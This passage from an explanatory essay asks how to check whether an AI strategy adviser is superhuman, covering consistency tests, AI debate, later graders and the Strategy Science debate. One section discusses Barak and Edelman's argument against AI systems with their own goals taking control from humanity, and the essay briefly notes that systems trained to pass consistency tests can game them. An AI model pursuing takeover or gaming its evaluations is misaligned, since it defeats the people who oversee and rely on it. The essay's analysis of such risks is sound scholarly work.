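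He suggests that firms could at first give an AI strategist formal authority in areas with a moderate amount of data, then withdraw that authority as people come to trust the system because of its successes. This would stop managers from ignoring good advice, but it would also remove their check on bad advice. In market entry, few successes would come in time to replace that check.

### Testing for contradictions

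People can spot some mistakes without knowing the right answer. If an adviser puts the chance of growth at 70 percent and the chance of a price war at 40 percent, and exactly one of them must happen, at least one figure is wrong. In 2023 the computer scientists Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing AI systems for such contradictions in areas where people can't judge the answers. They found that a strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and that a language model, acting as a judge, granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his record.

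These systems are old, but an evaluator can use the method on any adviser. For the appliance firm, she could reword the brief, list the options in a different order or rename the firm, none of which should change the recommendation. She could also raise the tariff in the brief and check that entry doesn't become more attractive.

The results limit how accurate the adviser can be. Suppose one of two options is right, and the system changes its recommendation between two equivalent versions of a brief in a share c of cases. It must be wrong on one version in each of those cases, so its average error rate is at least c/2. The AI umpire changed 15.9 percent of its wargame rulings on a second run, so if those rulings had right answers, it must have been wrong at least about 8 percent of the time. A system that changed 50 percent of its recommendations could be right at most 75 percent of the time.

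Consistency tests can refute a claim of superhuman skill, but passing them does little to support one. An adviser who always recommends staying out would pass every rewording test, because the recommendation never changes. The tests would show only that the adviser's error rate is at least zero, which is true of any adviser.

In later work on forecasting, Paleka and others measured contradictions by how much money a bettor could make from them. In the example above, an adviser who trusted both figures would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. They found that language models with fewer contradictions also tended to forecast more accurately. This makes consistency a useful sign of skill among ordinary systems before outcomes are known. It would be a weaker sign if developers trained systems to pass the tests, because a system can learn to make its answers consistent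 without learning anything about markets.

The tests still reveal many problems. Hullman argues that consistency and reliability have not improved as fast as capability, citing a February 2026 study of AI agents by Rabanser and colleagues.

### Two systems arguing before a judge

Another remedy is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and let a person decide. A person who couldn't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when an opponent points it out. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about the right answer to questions on a text that the judges couldn't see. Human judges who read the debates were right much more often than people who answered without help.

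The debaters in that experiment could quote the hidden text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In a debate about market entry, judges could similarly check quotations from the tariff or a rival's published accounts, but they could not look up how the rival will react.

Evans describes more recent work, closer to questions of judgment, in which he and his colleagues replaced a neutral AI adviser with one biased for or against the user's initial position. People became much better at telling true information from false, though less confident. When two AI systems argued in front of the user, with biases on either side of the user's own, people did better and also felt that their confidence better matched their accuracy. He concludes that current products are designed wrongly, because they settle internal disagreements out of the user's sight and present a polished answer.

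These experiments still needed information that was known to be true or false. In strategy, debate is most useful for finding omissions, because each side has a reason to mention whatever the other left out. If one system recommends entry and ignores the licensing option, its opponent can point out the omission. Debate can also narrow the dispute. If two systems disagree only about whether the chance of growth is above 47 percent, the board knows which forecast it needs.

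The judge must still decide who is right about that forecast, and a better debater on the wrong side may win. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot and both miss the point that matters. Csaszar predicts that systems that debate and filter alternatives will produce better strategies than a single prompt, but he presents this as a proposition for researchers to test.

### Recording advice for a later grader

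If no one today can judge the advice, a later AI system might be able to. An adviser would record its recommendation and the information it had. In ten years, or whenever people agree that a system is trustworthy enough, that system would grade the recommendation on a numerical scale. Until then, forecasters would predict the grade, and the client could use their predictions.

This could catch mistakes that today's judges can't see, and a grader could mark thousands of records cheaply. The grader could also consider the option the firm rejected, but its account of what would have happened would be another unchecked estimate.

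The grader would know how things turned out, so it might be as prone to outcome bias as Baron and Hershey's students. Telling it to ignore the result may not help, since language models forecast differently when they pretend not to know an outcome than when they really don't know it. A grader that has never seen the later period could avoid this problem. According to Felin, a team at the University of Zurich has trained language models only on books and newspapers published before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913.

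But such a grader would share the errors of its period. Felin and Matthias Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633 on every scientific text that existed then. It would classify Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun as wrong, because most of its training texts contradicted the claim. A fair grader would need to understand the world better than people did at the time, without knowing how the decision turned out, and nobody has shown how to build one.

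The plan also shifts the problem from certifying the adviser to certifying the grader. People might trust a later system because it excels at mathematics and short-range forecasting, where they can check it, but that doesn't establish that it can judge a merger. If it was developed from the adviser it is grading, it may rate recommendations more highly when they resemble its own. The forecasters' predictions have a related weakness, because forecasters are rewarded for guessing what the grader will rate highly, whether or not the grader is right.

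Keeping the records is still worthwhile, because any later method of judging requires the brief, the model version, the options considered and the stated odds.

### The Strategy Science debate

The seven researchers' essays appeared in a March 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*. The researchers disagree about whether AI can do strategy, and much of their disagreement is about checking the strategies it produces.

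Csaszar thinks AI systems could learn strategy as they learned chess, provided that the field makes it verifiable and so gives them a clear signal of success. His proposals include prediction tasks with known answers, expert ratings of AI plans against human ones, and tests of the abilities a board would want in a chief executive.

Felin's answer is no. He argues that AI systems learn what was common in the past, whereas a strategist has to form a theory about a future that doesn't resemble it. He even claims that a language model can produce nothing useful about the future beyond a summary of how people talk about it. That claim is hard to reconcile with AI systems that now match top human forecasters on many short-range questions. His argument is stronger for new kinds of business, which few forecasting questions cover.

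Hullman takes a position between these. She thinks AI systems could learn routine decisions, such as marketing campaigns, from past data, but for large, innovative decisions she doubts anyone knows what a correctly labelled example would look like. Mari Sako, who studies professions at Oxford, argues that people must first decide which problem to solve, and that this step is missing from exam questions, on which AI does well. Aaron Chatterji of Duke University, who was OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared, thinks firms will want a person to be accountable even if a machine could do the work.

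Lakhani wants to settle the matter by experiment. He cites a field trial in which consultants using GPT-4 did 40 percent better on tasks that suited the model and 20 percent worse on tasks that didn't. He wants open contests in which people, people with AI, and AI systems alone work on the same strategic problems and are scored objectively. The simulated companies described earlier are a start, though the largest have not yet included human players.

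The essay that opens the special issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, even if its reasoning there is shallow. Its example is algorithmic trading, where competition pushed firms to hand decisions to machines once the machines had a better record. The essay gives four conditions for handing over a decision, which an online shop's pricing meets and the appliance firm's choice does not.

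| Condition | Setting an online shop's prices | Entering a foreign market |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, credible feedback | Sales figures every day | One result after ten years |
| Limited or reversible losses | Change the price back | A factory that is hard to sell |
| A clear objective | Profit this quarter | Profit, growth and position against rivals |
| Someone accountable | The pricing manager | A board whose members may have left |

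The essay acknowledges that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. One study in the issue found that machine-learning models were better than human decision-makers at predicting how the stock market would react to acquisitions. A firm that used these predictions to choose acquisitions would favor deals that investors were likely to welcome on the day of the announcement, which may not be the deals that make money later.

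For decisions with no early results, the essay proposes scoring the reasoning itself, for example by the range of options considered, the soundness of the analogies or the calibration of the adviser's confidence. Another study in the issue gives a reason for caution about scoring the range of options. People working on a strategic problem with a language model considered it more broadly but in less depth, so they would have scored higher on breadth even though their foresight did not improve.

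The prediction about measurement also applies only to decisions that firms formally hand over. The essay notes that companies already use AI widely to scan markets and draft analyses, and supervise it lightly because people keep the final say. Evans's experiments suggest that people tend to adopt a single confident recommendation. A board could therefore keep the final say on every decision and still take most of its strategy from a system that nobody has measured.

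## Whether long-range strategy leaves room for superhuman skill

All the tests described so far check whether an AI adviser is better than the best human strategists. If strategy leaves little room to be better, they will show little or no difference, however good the adviser is. The best chess programs beat every human player, but no program can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play is easy and leads to a draw. Strategy is not easy, but it may also limit how far an adviser can surpass people, because past some point the future is too uncertain for anyone to see further than an experienced person can.

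In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (late 2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman responded to the fear that AI systems with goals of their own could take control from humanity. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubted that it would be much better than people at planning years ahead, which they thought a takeover would require.

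### The argument

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design. They call a goal long-term if nobody can judge the plan with confidence until someone has carried it out, as with a plan to raise a company's value over a decade.

1. Distant events become unpredictable. Forecasting errors grow with time until the best model does no better than a simple rule. For the weather, that could be the average for the time of year.
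2. Beyond that point, more intelligence adds little. Barak and Edelman cite Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters should concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, because effort is wasted on those that a rule of thumb can answer and those that nothing can.
3. Leaders don't come from the very top of cognitive tests. If processing information quickly were the key to running a company or a country, they should come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.
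4. Learning signals weaken as rewards recede. A system that learns by trial and error needs some attempts to succeed. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 35 percent of attempts survive ten steps, but only about 1 in 38,000 survive a hundred.

They conclude that AI will gain most on fairly short tasks that someone can grade. An AI engineer may far outperform a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any. They present this as more likely than not but don't claim to have proved it.

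The comparison is between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a firm run entirely by AI. This sets a high standard for superhuman strategic competence, because the best human strategists would have AI forecasters and analysts too.

### An adviser or a chief executive

Barak and Edelman distinguish two ways a company might use AI for strategy. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how its recommendation would improve something measurable. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People make the decision and evaluate the results.

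Barak and Edelman consider an AI chief executive that would choose a whole strategy with no short explanation, which would pay off only if the firm followed it to the end. They compare it to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every sequence of replies. The only full justification is the enormous tree of possible moves, so the firm would have to trust the system blindly. They see little evidence that such strategies work in a world with so much chance. They also doubt that boards would accept them, since people can't even agree on how good human chief executives are. Steve Jobs, for example, succeeded at Apple but did much less well at NeXT, the computer company he ran between his two periods at Apple.

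In practice the two cases overlap. A plan to sell at a loss can be explained briefly, but it works only if rivals don't cut their prices too, and the board would have to trust the adviser's estimate of how likely that is.

### Predicting the world and choosing well in it

Nobody can say whether a river will flood ten years from now, but a town beside it can decide whether to build a wall if it knows how often floods happen. If the chance of a flood is 2 percent a year and each flood costs $20 million, the expected damage over twenty years is $8 million, so a wall that costs $3 million and holds is a good investment.

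Revising a plan can be worth more than predicting. The appliance firm from the first section makes 52 million on average if it enters the market at once, given a 70 percent chance of growth and a 30 percent chance of a price war. Suppose an adviser suggests renting a small plant first, then building a factory if demand grows and leaving if a price war starts. The delay reduces the profit from growth to 90 million, but the firm still makes 5 million in a price war. The average is

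0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 5 = 64.5 million

A perfect forecast would let the firm enter only when demand was going to grow, which is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 million. Renting first gains 12.5 million of the 21 million that perfect foresight would add, even though the adviser who suggested it knew no more about the market than anyone else.

Some strategies are better than others even when events are unpredictable. Barak and Edelman could fairly reply that walls and rented plants are simple ideas, which a good human strategist would also think of and a board could easily check. To do better, an AI system would need to find robust plans that the best people miss, and how many of those exist is an open question.

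Superhuman skill is possible in poker despite a great deal of luck. Libratus's average win per hand was only about a ninetieth of the typical swing in one hand of the simulated games described earlier, but the advantage added up over 120,000 hands. Long-range strategy offers far fewer chances for an advantage to add up.

Small advantages can also accumulate outside games. If better decisions make a firm 1 percent larger each year than it would otherwise have been, it will be 28 percent larger after 25 years, even if its managers made those decisions without planning more than a year ahead. Rivalry can magnify a small edge too. For example, an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose when to attack. Critics of the essay made this point, and it weakens the inference from "nobody can see far" to "seeing slightly further is worth little", though it doesn't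 show that AI systems will see further.

### What leaders' test scores show

The figures for leaders come from Dal Bó and colleagues, who used the Swedish army's entrance tests. Barak and Edelman reproduce the results for men in several occupations.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
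| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large Swedish firm scored higher than about 80 percent of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88 percent. Barak and Edelman interpret the data as showing that jobs with longer horizons pay more but require less of the ability tested.

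American data show a similar ranking with higher numbers. Wai and Rindermann (2015) studied 1,991 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies and found that between 37.5 and 41 percent had attended an elite school and were therefore probably in the top 1 percent for cognitive ability, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015). But Wai and Rindermann also found that chief executives were not at the top when compared with groups such as judges, journalists and billionaires. Elite schooling is a rough proxy for cognitive ability, since family money can help people get into both a famous university and a boardroom.

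These figures are weaker evidence about the value of intelligence than they seem, because firms choose leaders for many qualities at once. Suppose a board could see exactly how well each of 1,000 candidates would perform and hired the best. Suppose also that cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.26 with performance, and that unrelated qualities such as judgment of people accounted for the rest. The best of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in performance, so the person hired would average 0.26 × 3.24 = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. That is about the Swedish figure for large firms, even though the example assumes that each equal increase in cognitive ability helps as much as the last.

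The same example gives little support to those who expect a huge advantage. At that rate, a candidate who was average in every other way would need cognitive ability more than 12 standard deviations above average to match the person hired. Nobody knows whether the effect would continue that far, and an AI system need not be average in its other qualities.

Real boards can't know in advance how well candidates would perform. Barak and Edelman argue in a footnote that firms pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if doing so were profitable. But studies of thousands of firms' accounts have not settled how much of a chief executive's record is luck. If boards can't recognise strategic skill, they can't select for it, and the abilities of the people they hire are poor evidence of what that skill would be worth.

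Edelman, commenting as benedelman on the forum LessWrong, agreed that this point "might be the weakest in the article". He thought good evidence about how intelligence affects long-range planning was very hard to find, and called this a major source of his uncertainty. But he said that even if smarter chief executives did better, a person with good AI tools for short tasks might get all of the benefit.

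A reader of the essay also questioned how it sorts jobs. Engineers and scientists often plan for years, while many executives aim at the next quarter and many politicians at the next election. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If so, the table doesn't compare long horizons with short ones.

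### Long tasks and long waits

AI systems can now complete far longer tasks than they could in 2022. The usual measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take on software tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader early that year. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably.

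The figures are much higher for work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. A model can write its own tests and keep correcting its program until it passes them, so it can recover from most mistakes. On two large software projects, AI systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a research problem that people had already worked on intensively, the same set-up made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue. These are one researcher's estimates from his own trials, and he thinks the models' judgment is improving substantially more slowly than their ability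 to carry out tasks.

As Barak and Edelman predicted, AI has gained most where someone can grade the work. But the results weaken their premise about learning signals, because a system can complete a task with a very distant reward if it can check its work along the way. Critics pointed out that language models learn a good deal about slow processes from text, even though their basic training only rewards predicting the next word. They also noted that planning for a decade consists largely of short pieces of thinking.

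None of this shows whether distant events are predictable, because a time horizon measures how long the work takes, not how long the result takes to arrive. A board can decide on a market entry in an afternoon and wait ten years to learn whether it was right, whereas a 16-hour programming task can be finished and tested within a day. The forecasting results are more relevant, but they cover only weeks or months, or events inside a simulation.

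### One large advantage may be enough

Another reader objected that Barak and Edelman's argument fails if an AI system has a large advantage in even one kind of strategy. Suppose strategy divides into ten areas, such as investment, alliances and research planning, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving room for a large advantage. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent.

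The true figure is probably lower, because the areas aren't independent. If chance outweighs planning in one market, it probably does in many others. An advantage in one area also helps in the others only if it can be turned into something useful there, as trading profits can. Even so, an evaluator would have to test each area separately, and could infer little about one from a failure in another.

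### Whether an advantage would show

Suppose the best human strategist is right on 60 percent of hard decisions, and an evaluator can eventually mark every decision right or wrong. With the same standards as before and separate records for the human and the AI system, the number of decisions needed to distinguish them depends heavily on the AI system's true hit rate.

If Barak and Edelman are right, the system might reach 62 percent, and detecting that would take about 7,300 decisions by each adviser. If it instead reaches 85 percent, about 38 decisions each are enough. An evaluator could collect that many from a few dozen firms, although the results would still take years to arrive.

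Suppose the evaluator can assess 100 decisions each and initially thinks that no advantage, a small one and a large one are equally likely.

| AI system's true hit rate | Chance that the test finds an advantage | Probability if it finds one | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no advantage) | 5% | 4% | 51% |
| 62% (small) | 9% | 8% | 49% |
| 85% (large) | 99% | 88% | under 1% |

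A test that finds no advantage almost rules out a large one, but it barely changes the relative odds of a small advantage versus none. A small advantage can still be valuable. If the right choice is worth $50 million more than the wrong one, raising the chance of making it by two percentage points is worth $1 million per decision. A system that did this over ten thousand such decisions would add $10 billion, but a test of a hundred decisions could not show the advantage.

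The failure would also be evidence only about the system tested. It could mean that strategic skill has a low ceiling or that this system was not good enough yet, and people would favor the explanation that fit what they already believed.

A better test of the ceiling would compare systems of increasing ability on the same decisions. If each new generation improved on short-range decisions but stopped improving on long-range ones, that would support Barak and Edelman. They call for similar work on how noise affects learning systems of different sizes. A simulator would make the comparison practical, since the evaluator could vary the amount of chance and run each system thousands of times. But the designers would choose how much chance the simulated market contains, so the results wouldn't show how much there is in the real one, which is what the dispute is about.
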